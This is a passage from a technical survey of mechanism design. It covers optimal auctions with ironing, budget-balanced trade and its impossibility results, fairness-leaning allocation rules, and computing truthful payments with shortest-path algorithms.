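1. The first maximises revenue over allocations and payments together. It keeps only the honesty constraints between neighbouring values, which imply the rest.
2. Take the dual, and set to zero the multipliers on the constraints against overstating one's value. This narrows a minimisation, so its value can only rise.
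3. Take the dual again. The result is a program that maximises total virtual value over non-decreasing allocation rules, and the payment formula appears as one of its constraints.
4. Every solution of the last program satisfies the constraints of the first, so its value cannot be higher. All the values in the chain are therefore equal.

The chain also shows that the constraints against understating must hold with equality in every optimal auction. Probability can reach the higher values only through the lower ones, so each upward arc carries a positive weight. The shape of the constraints has two further consequences. The corner points of the set of allocations consist entirely of zeros and ones, so some optimal auction uses no lotteries. And with independent values on a line, an auction that is optimal among those with truthful dominant strategies is also optimal among those where honesty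 is best only on average, so the stronger requirement does not reduce the seller's revenue. Edith Elkind's earlier treatment of the discrete case showed optimality only among dominant-strategy auctions.

### When virtual values fall

Virtual values need not rise with true values. Let L, M and H value the unit at 4, 7 and 10, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Their virtual values are 2, −2 and 10. The seller would like to serve L and H but not M, but no payments can make this allocation truthful, because the probability of getting the unit would fall from L to M.

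The remedy is *ironing*, which averages virtual values over neighbouring types and treats those types alike. The average for L and M is 10/7, which is positive, so the seller serves everyone at a price of 4 and earns 4, compared with 2.8 at a price of 7 and 3 at a price of 10. In the shipping plan, ironing adds a circular flow of weight 4/35 from L to M and back. This lowers L's virtual value and raises M's until the two are equal. It adds nothing to the shipping cost, because L and M get the same outcome and the circuit therefore has length zero. Malakhov and Vohra prove that some optimal choice of these extra weights always leaves the virtual values in non-decreasing order, and note that ironing discrete types only requires solving a linear program.

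The seller still needs ironing when buyers can understate their values but not overstate them, so that L cannot claim to be M. Suppose the seller served L and H at 4 and left M out. M could claim to be L and gain 3, so the seller would have to pay M 3 for an honest report. Average revenue would be 2.4 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 3.3, still below 4. *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* (Yoon, 2026) proves that ruling out overstatement never raises the best revenue for one object, finitely many values and any number of bidders with independent types. John Moore had proved this for a single bidder in 1984 and left the case of many bidders open. Yoon's proof converts the multipliers for monotonicity into multipliers for a problem with no monotonicity constraint, where the gain the seller must leave each type depends on the largest allocation given to any lower type.

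*Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships* (Loertscher and Wasser, 2019) finds the mechanisms that maximise any weighted average of revenue and total value for any division of ownership. The solution involves ironing around each partner's critical (worst-off) type, which usually lies inside the range of values and depends on the mechanism.

### Several goods

On a line, every non-decreasing rule has the same shortest paths from ∅, so the virtual values do not depend on the rule. This is no longer true when types have two dimensions. Malakhov and Vohra attribute the difference to the constraints between pairs of types where one is higher in the first dimension and the other is higher in the second. No chain of horizontal and vertical steps implies these constraints, and the shortest path to a type can change with the allocation. The seller therefore has to find the allocation and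 the shipping plan together.

Recent work does this by constructing the plan first. *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms* (2025) builds on the 2019 duality framework of Cai and colleagues. If a plan's virtual values lead to an allocation that voluntary payments can support, and the revenue equals the plan's cost, the plan and the mechanism are both optimal. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) uses deep learning to find such revenue bounds for dominant-strategy auctions on a grid of values, then relates them to the best revenue when values are continuous. *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026) bounds how much a seller can lose by selling items separately under any distribution, so the probabilities are also unknowns. The problem is no longer linear, but well-chosen flows still give bounds, including a tight dual bound for two items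 with independent, identically distributed values.

*Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values* (2026) settles when a seller facing one buyer should price each item at the highest value the buyer could have for it. This is optimal exactly when a shipping plan exists that meets three conditions:

- Probability may flow from one type to another only if the second has the top value for every item for which the first does. Otherwise the second type would lose by imitating the first, and an arc whose constraint is slack carries no weight.
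- The flow into a type is at most its own probability plus the flow out of it.
- For each item that a type values below the top, the flow out of the type, weighted by the rise in value along each arc, must be at least the type's probability times its value for the item.

When one unit is for sale and the buyer values it at 10 (type H, with probability p) or 4 (type L), the flow from L to H can be at most p, and six times that flow must be at least 4(1 − p). Some flow satisfies both conditions exactly when p ≥ 0.4, the threshold found above.

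With two items, each independently worth 10 with probability p and 4 otherwise, the threshold for p rises to 4/7. This is because each of the two types that value just one item at 10 must send at least ⅔p(1 − p) to the type that values both at 10, which can receive at most p² in total. At p = ½, the best separate price for each item is 10, which earns 10 in total on average, whereas offering only the pair at 14 earns 10.5.

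## Payments that must sum to zero, 1977 to 2026

So far, the designer could keep a surplus or pay a subsidy. When a buyer and a seller trade without a broker, nobody can do either, so whatever one pays, the other must receive. *Budget balance* requires the agents' payments to sum to zero at every profile of reports. Each profile adds a linear equation that links the agents' payments, and these equations merge the small systems into one. With three agents who have two types each, the 12 separate systems become a single system with eight extra equations.

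### What balance adds to the test

Each agent i has a type graph for each list of the others' reports, and each graph includes a node ∅ for staying out. For agent i, a profile w corresponds to the node for i's own report in the graph for the others' reports. Let Nᵢ(w) be the net inflow at that node, which is the total weight on arcs that end there, including the participation arc from ∅, minus the total weight on arcs that start there.

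Without balance, agent i's payment at w cancels when Nᵢ(w) = 0. The balance equation at w is a pair of opposite inequalities, and their two weights combine into one number k(w) of either sign. This number enters the coefficient of every agent's payment at w, so all the payments cancel exactly when

N₁(w) = N₂(w) = … = Nₙ(w) = k(w) for every profile w.

Balanced, truthful and voluntary payments exist exactly when the sum of weight times length is non-negative for every weighting of this kind. The balance equations add nothing to the sum because their right-hand sides are zero.

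With unrestricted subsidies, no certificate could use a participation constraint. When payments must sum to zero, weight can leave ∅ and stay at a profile, provided that the same amount stays there in every agent's graph. Voluntary participation can then make a rule infeasible. If the designer may keep a surplus but may not run a deficit, k(w) cannot be negative, which leaves fewer weightings to check.

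### A trade that needs a subsidy

A seller loses either 0 or 3 by giving up an item, and a buyer values it at 1 or 4. The designer wants them to trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, which is every case except a cost of 3 and a value of 1. Either trader can stay out and get zero.

Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 4. When the cost is 0, the buyer gets the item whether they report 1 or 4, so the price must be the same for both reports. A buyer with value 1 will pay at most 1, so the price is at most 1. When the value is 4, the seller sells whether they report 0 or 3, so the seller must receive the same amount for both reports. A seller with cost 3 needs at least 3, so that amount is at least 3. Somebody else must therefore provide at least 2.

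Write p_B and p_S for the two payments, with the cost first and the value second in the brackets. The seller's payments are negative because the seller receives money. The certificate puts a weight of 1 on each of four constraints:

| Constraint | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Buyer with value 4 does not report 1 | p_B(0, 4) − p_B(0, 1) ≤ 0 |
| Buyer with value 1 takes part | p_B(0, 1) ≤ 1 |
| Seller with cost 0 does not report 3 | p_S(0, 4) − p_S(3, 4) ≤ 0 |
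| Seller with cost 3 takes part | p_S(3, 4) ≤ −3 |

These inequalities add up to p_B(0, 4) + p_S(0, 4) ≤ −2, but budget balance requires the sum to be zero. In the buyer's graph, one unit of weight goes from ∅ through value 1 to value 4. In the seller's graph, one unit goes from ∅ through cost 3 to cost 0. Both units end at the profile (0, 4), so k is 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Since k is never negative, the payments would still be infeasible if the mechanism were allowed to keep a surplus.

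The usual way to make efficient trade truthful is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which uses Groves payments. Each agent receives the others' reported value for the outcome, minus an amount the agent cannot influence. If that amount is what the others would get without a trade, which is zero here, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. A false report cannot improve a trader's price and can only cause a losing trade or prevent a profitable one. But each trader keeps the entire gain from trade, so the mechanism requires a subsidy equal to that gain, which is 4 at the profile (0, 4).

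The designer can stay within the VCG family and charge each trader an extra amount equal to the gain that would remain if that trader had their least favourable type. The distances from ∅ give the largest payments. Each cell of the table gives what the buyer pays and what the seller receives.

| Cost, value | Gain from trade | VCG | VCG less the weakest type's gain | Distances from ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
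| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 0, 4 | 4 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| 3, 1 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Average subsidy, all profiles equally likely | | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The payments in the last two columns both attain the minimum subsidy of 2 at (0, 4). The payments given by distances from ∅ also produce a surplus of 1 at two other profiles.

### The smallest subsidy for an efficient rule

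Kinoshita, Osogami and Miyaguchi (2024), in *Socially efficient mechanism on the minimum budget*, apply the distances from ∅ to any efficient rule. They require efficiency, dominant-strategy honesty and ex post participation but not balance, so a broker covers any shortfall. The broker must know the finite list of types each agent could have. Each agent pays as much as possible at every profile, so the broker's total outlay is always as small as possible.

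When several outcomes tie for the highest total value, the choice between them can change the subsidy. In one example, with amounts in units of 5, agent A has two possible types. The first type gains 5 from the efficient outcome. For the second type, two outcomes tie, and one costs A 10 while the other costs agent B 10.

- If the rule picks the outcome that costs A 10, it must pay the second type 10. The first type would lose nothing under that outcome, so it could claim the 10 by lying. It already gets 5 from the outcome it receives when honest, and the broker must add another 5.
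- If the rule picks the outcome that costs B 10, the second type of A receives nothing. The broker can then charge the first type 5.

Kinoshita and colleagues compared the method with the cheapest voluntary VCG mechanism (fourth column of the table). They drew each agent's value for each outcome at random from the whole numbers between −100 and 100. With 16 agents, the distances from ∅ gave a lower total in 88.3% of cases. The saving tended to grow with the number of agents and outcomes. It was largest when each agent had a moderate number of possible types, because an agent with only one type has nothing to conceal, while very many types leave little freedom in the payments.

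### The impossibility results

Balanced truthful payments are impossible in the trade example only because participation is voluntary. If the designer could compel both traders to take part, a price of 2 for every trade would be truthful and balanced. The buyer with value 1 would lose 1 when the cost is 0, and the seller with cost 3 would lose 1 when the value is 4, but neither could avoid the trade by lying.

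Adding more types removes this solution. Suppose the cost can be any number from 0 to 3 and the value any number from 1 to 4. By Holmstrom's (1979) uniqueness theorem, only VCG payments then make an efficient rule truthful. The subsidy is therefore the gain from trade minus a function of the cost and a function of the value. If the subsidy were zero everywhere, the gain would be the sum of those two functions, and the gains at (cost, value) = (0, 1) and (3, 4) would have the same total as the gains at (0, 4) and (3, 1). The totals are 2 and 4, so balance fails even if participation is compulsory.

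Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that this failure is typical. In a broad class of problems with public and private goods, any mechanism that agents cannot manipulate misses the optimum at almost every profile. Leftover money counts as a loss because the agents could have shared it.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont obtained impossibility results for public decisions in 1977. *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* states them for a group that can always keep the status quo, where each member's value for any other option can be any real number. Every efficient, dominant-strategy mechanism with voluntary participation runs a deficit at some profile, so none can balance exactly at every profile.

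Under a VCG mechanism, an agent's utility is the group's total gain plus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Whatever the others report, the agent could have a type that makes the total gain zero, and that type's utility must not be negative. The added amount is therefore at least zero, so every agent's utility is at least the total gain. With n agents and a gain of S, utilities sum to at least nS, so the subsidy must be at least (n − 1)S to cover the deficit.

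### Posted prices

A designer who insists on balance can give up some efficient trades instead. Suppose the mechanism uses no lotteries and neither trader may lose at any profile. When there is no trade, neither trader can owe money, so both payments are zero. When there is a trade, neither trader's price can depend on that trader's own report, since reports that lead to the same outcome must have the same payment. Balance makes the two prices equal, so trades that differ in only one report have the same price. In the example, the trades at (0, 1), (0, 4) and (3, 4) would therefore share a price that is at most 1 and at least 3, so the mechanism cannot include all three.

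In *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) concluded that posted prices are essentially the only trading mechanisms in which each trader has a dominant strategy. A posted price is fixed in advance, and trade happens if both sides accept it. In *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade*, Schwartz and Wen (2018) give the theorem's conditions as dominant-strategy honesty, ex post participation and balance, and allow the posted price to be drawn at random. They also construct a mechanism that may retain a surplus and yields larger average gains from trade than any posted price. In *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021) extend the theorem to bargaining over the quantities of several goods, for mechanisms without lotteries.

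In the example, a price of 1 prevents the trade at (3, 4) and a price of 3 prevents the trade at (0, 1). If all four profiles are equally likely, the average gain is 1.25 with either price, compared with 1.5 under efficient trade. Choosing randomly among posted prices does no better.

When the traders have only a few types, other mechanisms are possible, as *Robust bilateral trade with discrete types* also finds. The following one is balanced and truthful, and nobody ever loses:

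| Cost, value | Chance of trade | Price if they trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | ⅔ | 1 |
| 0, 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | ⅔ | 3 |
| 3, 1 | 0 | – |

A buyer with value 4 facing a seller with cost 0 is indifferent between trading for certain at a price of 2 and having a two-thirds chance of trading at a price of 1, since both give an expected gain of 2. A seller with cost 0 facing a buyer with value 4 is indifferent in the same way. The average gain from trade is 4/3, more than any posted price achieves. If the buyer's value could also be 2 or 3, a buyer with either value would report 1 rather than 4, and the designer would have to satisfy more constraints to keep the mechanism truthful.

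### Honesty on average

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that a mechanism can be both efficient and exactly balanced if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average when the others are honest. In their mechanism, each agent receives the expected value of the outcome to the others, given that agent's report. The others fund this payment, which cannot affect their incentives because it does not depend on their reports.

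Suppose the costs and values in the example are independent and equally likely. The buyer pays the seller the sum of two amounts, so the payments balance. The first amount is 2.5, the average of the buyer's two values, if the seller reports 0, and 2, half of 4, if the seller reports 3. The second is 1.5, half of the cost of 3, if the buyer reports 4, and zero if the buyer reports 1. The buyer's average payoff is −1.75 with value 1 and 0.25 with value 4, and the seller's is 3.25 with cost 0 and 1.25 with cost 3. The buyer with value 1 would rather stay out. If the seller handed back a fixed 1.75 to prevent this, the seller with cost 3 would have an average payoff of −0.5.

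Farkas' lemma shows exactly what participation adds. Each agent now has a single type graph, with averages as lengths, and every constraint multiplies a payment by the probability of the others' reports. If types are independent, the payments of agent i at w cancel when

Nᵢ(θ) / πᵢ(θ) = k(w) / π(w),

where θ is i's type in w, Nᵢ(θ) is the net inflow there, and πᵢ(θ) and π(w) are the probabilities of the type and the profile. The left side depends only on agent i's type. The same equation holds for another agent j, with a left side that depends only on j's type. So the ratio is one constant k, the same for all agents and all profiles.

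If participation is compulsory, no weight enters from ∅, so k = 0 and only ordinary cycles remain. Requiring balance then adds no further condition. If some payments make a rule truthful on average, balanced payments can too, whether or not the rule is efficient.

If participation is voluntary, k can be positive, and each type must absorb weight in proportion to its probability. For each agent, this is the problem of shipping probability from ∅ at least cost, and the minimum cost is the largest average payment the designer can collect from that agent. Balanced payments therefore exist exactly when these largest average payments add up to at least zero. Kos and Messner prove the same result for type sets of any size, provided that each agent has a critical type, the one that gains least from taking part.

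In the example, the last column of the table above averages to exactly zero, so efficient trade is just possible. It can be achieved with prices of 1 at (0, 1), 2 at (0, 4) and 3 at (3, 4), and no payment when there is no trade. A buyer with value 4 gets 1.5 on average whether they report 4 or 1, and a seller with cost 0 is likewise indifferent between honesty and lying. These are the prices from the lottery mechanism, but trade is now certain at all three profiles. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, because a buyer with value 4 who knew that the cost was 0 would report 1 and pay 1 instead of 2.

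If the cost is 0 with probability a and the value is 4 with probability b, the test becomes a + b ≥ 4ab. It fails when a and b are both 0.6, because the profile that needs a subsidy then occurs too often. Kos and Messner give the formula for any two costs and two values, a case Matsuo had settled in 1989.

### Trade when values fill an interval

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the best-known negative result for honesty on average. If the cost and the value are independent, each has positive density on an interval, and the two intervals overlap, no mechanism with voluntary participation trades efficiently without an outside subsidy. With F₁ as the distribution of the cost and F₂ as that of the value, the smallest average subsidy is

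∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt,

taken from the lowest value to the highest cost.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A buyer with value θ can be charged at most θ²/2 on average, or 1/6 across all buyers. A seller with cost c must receive at least (1 − c²)/2 on average, or 1/3 across all sellers. The shortfall of 1/6 matches the formula and equals the average gain from efficient trade.

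Without a subsidy, the traders do best in this case by trading only when the value exceeds the cost by at least ¼, which preserves 27/32 (about 84%) of the efficient gain. A simple game studied by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint.

Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that the theorem needs the positive density, and that some two-type examples allow efficient trade. In the example here, with equal odds, no subsidy is necessary on average. Now suppose that every cost from 0 to 3 and every value from 1 to 4 is possible, but nearly all the probability stays on the original types. Between 1 and 3, F₁ and 1 − F₂ are then both close to ½, so the formula gives a subsidy of about ½, however rare the intermediate types are. The mechanism must still give those types an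 incentive to report truthfully, and the added constraints remove the freedom in setting payments that made the balanced prices possible.

### Correlated types

If types are correlated, let πₛ(r) again be the probability that type s assigns to the list r, and let aᵢ(θ) be the total weight arriving at θ, including weight from ∅. The payments cancel when

aᵢ(θ) π_θ(r) − Σₛ λᵢ(θ, s) πₛ(r) = k(w) for every agent i and every profile w = (θ, r).

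If participation is compulsory, every rule that has truthful payments also has truthful payments that sum to zero, if and only if these equations force every k(w) to be zero. This condition depends only on beliefs. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet introduced a sufficient condition of this kind, called compatibility, and with Jacques Crémer they published a necessary and sufficient one in 2004.

Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, prove that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for balanced payments with voluntary participation to support every rule whose expected total value is non-negative. The first is Cremer and McLean's condition. The second, *Identifiability*, requires that for any distribution of reports other than the true one, at least one agent has a report for which the distribution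 of the others' reports is not a mixture of the distributions that accompany the agent's true types. The designer then knows that this agent is not the only one lying.

The multipliers give a short proof that the two conditions are sufficient when every profile has positive probability:

1. Let P(w) be the probability of w, and choose a large number M. By the cancelling equations, M·P(w) − k(w) is, after scaling, a distribution in which every report by every agent comes with a mixture of this kind.
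2. Identifiability allows only one such distribution, P itself. So k(w) = k·P(w) for some constant k.
3. The equations now say that each type's belief, multiplied by some number, equals a non-negative combination of the other types' beliefs. By Cremer and McLean's condition, all the weights λ on honesty constraints must be zero.
4. Only participation weights are left, in proportion to the probabilities of the types. The one remaining test is that the expected total value of the rule is non-negative.

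Almost all beliefs satisfy both conditions if there are at least three agents and none has more types than the others have type profiles. That result does not cover two traders with two types each. Write each profile as the seller's cost followed by the buyer's value, and suppose (0, 4) and (3, 1) each have probability 0.3 while (0, 1) and (3, 4) each have probability 0.2. Each trader's belief depends on their type, so an outside designer could use side bets to extract all their gains from trade. But balanced payments cannot support efficient trade. Let A be what the buyer pays the seller at (0, 1) and C what the buyer pays at (3, 4). Adding the honesty constraints of the buyer with value 4 and the seller with cost 0 gives C − A ≤ 1.6, but the participation constraints of the buyer with value 1 and the seller with cost 3 give C − A ≥ 2.

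The correlation can also make efficient trade possible. If we swap the probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, the upper limit on C − A rises to 2.4, because the profile that needs a subsidy becomes less likely.

### Knowing the size of the gain

*Information Requirements* (October 2026) keeps dominant strategies, efficiency and voluntary participation, but relaxes the assumption that the designer knows nothing about the agents' values. Someone outside the group of n agents supplies a number r, which is valid if the largest total gain S over the status quo is either zero or between (n − 1)r/n and r. With two agents, a positive S must be between r/2 and r.

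For two traders, the mechanism is VCG with a fee of r/2 for each if they trade, and they trade only if the gain, S, is at least r/2. The buyer pays the cost plus r/2, and the seller receives the value minus r/2. Each ends up with S − r/2, which is zero when S = r/2 and half the gain when S = r. The remaining r − S leaves the group. If the range of gains were any wider, the traders would lose when S was below r/2 or the payments would run a deficit when S was above r. The paper proves that less precise information of this kind is not enough.

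Exact balance requires r = S, so someone must know the gain exactly. In the trade example, r = 4 at the profile (0, 4) gives a price of 2. With n parties the permitted range has width r/n, so ten parties need an estimate that exceeds the true bottom of the range by at most 10% of r, while two parties need an estimate accurate only to within a factor of two.

The paper's main illustration is a boundary dispute between two farmers. Land records and crop yields might put bounds on the gain without revealing what each farmer wants. Even if r is wrong, honest reporting remains a dominant strategy and nobody loses by taking part, but the other properties can fail. If r = 1 at (0, 4), the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 3.5, and the deficit is 3. If r = 10, there is no trade. A mediator who fears a deficit therefore has a reason to choose a high r, though this hurts the traders. The analysis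 does not cover the mediator's incentives or the cost of finding out the gain.

### Uncertainty about the payment rule

Sometimes the problem is a surplus. In a second-price auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, the winner pays 6, and a group that runs the auction for itself may want the money back. Returning it in equal shares would change the incentives, because the second-highest bidder could raise their own refund by bidding more. Martin Bailey and Ruggiero Cavallo proposed refunds that do not depend on the recipient's own bid. If each bidder gets a third of the lower of the other two bids, the refunds are ⅓, ⅓ and 2, which leaves 3⅓ of the 6 undistributed.

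In *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, Odahara (2026) makes payments sum to zero by relaxing the assumption that bidders maximise expected utility. The designer publishes two payment rules before the bidding and selects one afterwards by a procedure that cannot depend on the bids. Bidders do not know how likely each rule is, and they judge each bid by whichever rule would leave them worse off.

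| | Original payment | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 (bids 9) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 (bids 6) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Bidder 3 (bids 1) | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas are assigned to bidders by name, not by rank, so at every profile of bids, rule A is worse for bidder 1 and rule B is worse for bidders 2 and 3. Each bidder's worst payment is always the original one, so honest bidding stays a dominant strategy by this standard. The same method can balance any truthful rule that never runs a deficit. It cannot balance the payments at the profile (0, 4) in the trade example, where the traders need outside money.

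If everybody knew the probabilities, the method would fail. Each bidder's average payment would have to equal the original payment, so the averages would add up to 6. But each rule's payments add up to zero, so the averages must also add up to zero.

Partial knowledge makes the transfers larger. Suppose bidders know that each rule has a probability of at least 0.4. The payments that preserve their incentives are then 18, −9 and −9 under rule A, and −12, 6 and 6 under rule B. Bidder 1 might have to pay 18 for an item worth 9, and the losers might have to pay 6 for nothing. Odahara proves that some such loss is unavoidable in a second-price auction with positive revenue if every agent's worst case gives every rule some probability. A loser whose payments average zero and who never pays under any rule must also never receive anything. Since the payments sum to zero, the winner's average payment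 is then zero too, which contradicts positive revenue.

Even the original pair of rules relies heavily on bidders being pessimistic. Bidder 2 could increase her bid from 6 to 8, which would raise her refund from 3 to 4 under rule A and change nothing under rule B. She is indifferent if she looks only at the worst case, but she would rather overbid if she gives rule A any weight.

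## Building payments for a chosen allocation rule, 2002 to 2026

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy for any rule that maximises total value. A designer with a different aim, such as fair division, has no ready formula and must derive payments from the incentive inequalities.

Suppose two agents divide one unit of a good, and each values a share in proportion to its size. The designer wants both to get the same value from their shares. The other agent values the whole unit at 4, and this agent values it at 10 or 4. Equal utility then gives this agent a share of 4/14 if its value is 10 and 1/2 if its value is 4. The two-type test multiplies the difference in value by the difference in share:

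6 × (4/14 − 1/2) = 6 × (−3/14) = −9/7.

The result is negative, so no payments make the allocation rule truthful. An agent with value 10 accepts the smaller share only if it pays at least 15/7 less than an agent with value 4. But an agent with value 4 loses only 6/7 in value by taking the smaller share, so it would claim to have value 10 to get the discount.

### A mild preference for equality

Sinha and Anastasopoulos study rules that lean towards equality without insisting on it. Their rule picks the outcome that maximises the sum over agents of

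z − εg(z),

where z is the value the agent gets, g is a bounded convex function and ε ≥ 0. At ε = 0 the rule maximises total value. As ε grows, extra value counts for less when it goes to someone who already has a lot.

For agents with two types each, such a rule f has truthful, voluntary payments exactly when it passes the two-type test. Their printed theorem mistakenly repeats the term v(f(H), H) where it should have v(f(L), H). For the 10-and-4 buyer, the misprinted condition reduces to 2 ≥ 4, so it would wrongly reject that buyer. The proof in their appendix has the correct inequality.

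They then show that if the rule meets a condition at ε = 0, a small enough ε always passes. They fix an agent and the others' reports.

1. When the agent's type is H, the rule picks f(H), so f(H) scores at least as high as f(L) on the designer's objective. Let K_H ≥ 0 be the margin. Define K_L in the same way for type L.
2. Add the two margins. The other agents' terms cancel, because each outcome appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.
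3. What remains is an equation for the margin by which the rule passes the test. It equals K_H + K_L + ε[g(v(f(H), H)) + g(v(f(L), L)) − g(v(f(H), L)) − g(v(f(L), H))].
4. If K_H + K_L is positive at ε = 0, it stays positive for small ε by continuity. The bracket is bounded, so its contribution shrinks with ε, and the total stays positive.

The argument needs K_H + K_L to be strictly positive. It does not cover the case where both types get the same outcome at ε = 0 but different outcomes as soon as ε rises above 0.

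The fair-split example shows where the limit is. It uses g(z) = z² and splits the unit evenly when the two values are equal. When ε is at least 0.03, an agent with value 10 facing a value of 4 gets a share of (6 + 32ε)/(232ε).

| ε | Share with value 10 | Share with value 4 | Two-type test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 1/2 | 0.93 |
| 1/14 ≈ 0.071 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1/2 | −0.62 |
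| 0.175 | 4/14 | 1/2 | −9/7 |

Payments exist only up to ε = 1/14, below the ε = 0.175 at which the objective exactly reproduces the equal-utility split. So a designer can move some way from efficiency towards equality, but has to stop when the agent who values the good more would start to get less of it.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos would prefer to use the objective z^(1−ε), which their formula approximates for small ε. When each agent's valuation is proportional to its share, this objective divides the unit in proportion to each agent's value raised to the power (1 − ε)/ε. The share rises with the value for every ε between 0 and 1, so payments exist for any number of types. At ε = 1/2, the agent with value 10 gets 10/14, the reverse of the equal-utility split.

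### The study with 10 and 90 agents

Sinha and Anastasopoulos's numerical study addresses a different problem from their two-type theorem. Honesty need only be best on average (Bayesian incentive compatibility), taxes must sum to zero, and participation is compulsory. They require that no agent can raise the expected total value by misreporting. Honesty is then optimal for each agent if it receives the others' value for the outcome, and the belief condition for balanced taxes allows these payments to be adjusted to sum to zero without changing incentives.

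Agents in the study share one unit, and a share x is worth θ(2x − x²) to an agent of type θ, which is either 1 or 0.75. With ten agents, five of each type, maximising total value gives each high type a fifth of the unit and the low types nothing. The study measures inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have the same utility and close to 1 when one agent has all of it.

| | 10 agents | 90 agents |
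|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on ε | about 1.504 | above 5 |
| Largest ε in the study | 1.5 | 5 |
| Fall in the mean Gini coefficient | 42 percentage points | 80 percentage points |
| Standard deviation of taxes, at ε = 0 and at the largest ε | 0.134 and 0.0001 | 0.046 and 0.0035 |

The bound of 1.504 is the value of ε at which the objective gives every agent exactly a tenth, whatever the reports. For 90 agents, the corresponding value is about 12.9. Taxes almost vanish at ε = 1.5 because a report hardly changes the allocation, which leaves hardly anything to charge for. The study shows a large gain in equality with almost no taxes, but it does not show how far ε could rise if truthful reporting had to be a dominant strategy.

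Even when honesty is an equilibrium, the agents might settle on a different one. To rule this out, Sinha and Anastasopoulos let each agent also request a small adjustment to its share, within a fixed range, at a price equal to the marginal value of its reported type. An honest agent wants no adjustment. If an agent lied, the price differs from its true marginal value, so it wants to trade as much as possible. A heavy fine at the limit of the range prevents this from being an equilibrium. The construction needs strict incentives for honesty, smooth and strictly concave values, and a consistent ordering of the types' marginal values.

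### Computing payments or a negative cycle

When an agent has more than two types, a computer can run the no-negative-cycle test and produce the payments in the same pass. The standard method, the Bellman–Ford algorithm from the 1950s, is run separately for each agent and each list of the others' reports.

1. Find the outcome for each possible report and calculate the arc lengths of the type graph. Add the node ∅ for staying out, with an arc to each type.
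2. Give ∅ the distance 0 and every type an infinite distance.
3. In each round, set each type's distance to the smallest total of a node's distance from the previous round plus the arc from that node, if this is lower than its present distance. Record which node gave the new distance.
4. Run m rounds. A path from ∅ that repeats no type has at most m arcs, so the distances are now final unless there is a negative cycle.
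5. Run one more round. If nothing changes, the distances are the largest truthful, voluntary payments. If some distance falls, trace the recorded nodes back from that type. The route has m + 1 arcs, so it repeats a type, and the stretch between the two visits is a negative cycle.

The rule for types x, y and z has a cycle of length −3, and the failure shows up in the fourth round. If x values outcome a at 14 instead of 10, the distances stop changing.

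| Round | Distances of x, y, z when x values a at 10 | Distances when x values a at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 14, 10, 10 |
| 2 | 9, 9, 9 | 13, 10, 9 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 12, 10, 9 |
| 4 | 7, 7, 7 | 12, 10, 9 |

In the right-hand column, the designer charges 12 for a, 10 for b and 9 for c. In the left-hand column, the distances would keep decreasing forever.

The designer can also use a negative cycle to find which reports rule out truthful payments. If every type on the cycle gets the same outcome, the arcs between them have length zero and the cycle is no longer negative. Often a smaller change is enough. Suppose x values a at 10 and the designer gives a to y as well as to x, leaving c for z. The rule is now truthful if c costs between 1 and 2 more than a, and the total value rises from 30 to 31.

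With several agents, the designer must rerun the test after every change, because the outcome at one profile is part of every agent's graph. In the fair-split example, an even split at the profile (10, 4) repairs the first agent's graph when the second reports 4, and the second agent's graph when the first reports 10.

### Running times

Bellman–Ford takes a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes times the number of arcs. For a type graph with m nodes this is about m³, or a million steps for 100 types. Faster methods for whole-number lengths appeared in 2022, but Bellman–Ford remained the fastest for arbitrary real lengths until Jeremy Fineman's algorithm of 2024. *An n²⁺ᵒ⁽¹⁾ Time Algorithm for Single-Source Negative Weight Shortest Paths* (Khanna and Song, 2026) gives a randomised method that takes slightly more than m² steps on a graph with m nodes. A type graph has about m²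 arcs, so this is little more than the time needed to read them. *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (Hair, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that comes almost as close to the reading time on graphs with few arcs, which would help when each agent can imitate only a few other types.

Neither result reduces the number of graphs, which is the larger obstacle. With n agents and m types each, there are n·mⁿ⁻¹ graphs. Ten agents with two types each need 5,120 graphs, and ten agents with ten types each need ten billion. If the rule treats agents symmetrically and all have the same two possible types, only the number of high types among the other agents matters, so ninety agents need 90 graphs instead of about 5.6 × 10²⁸.

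### Letting the computer choose the rule

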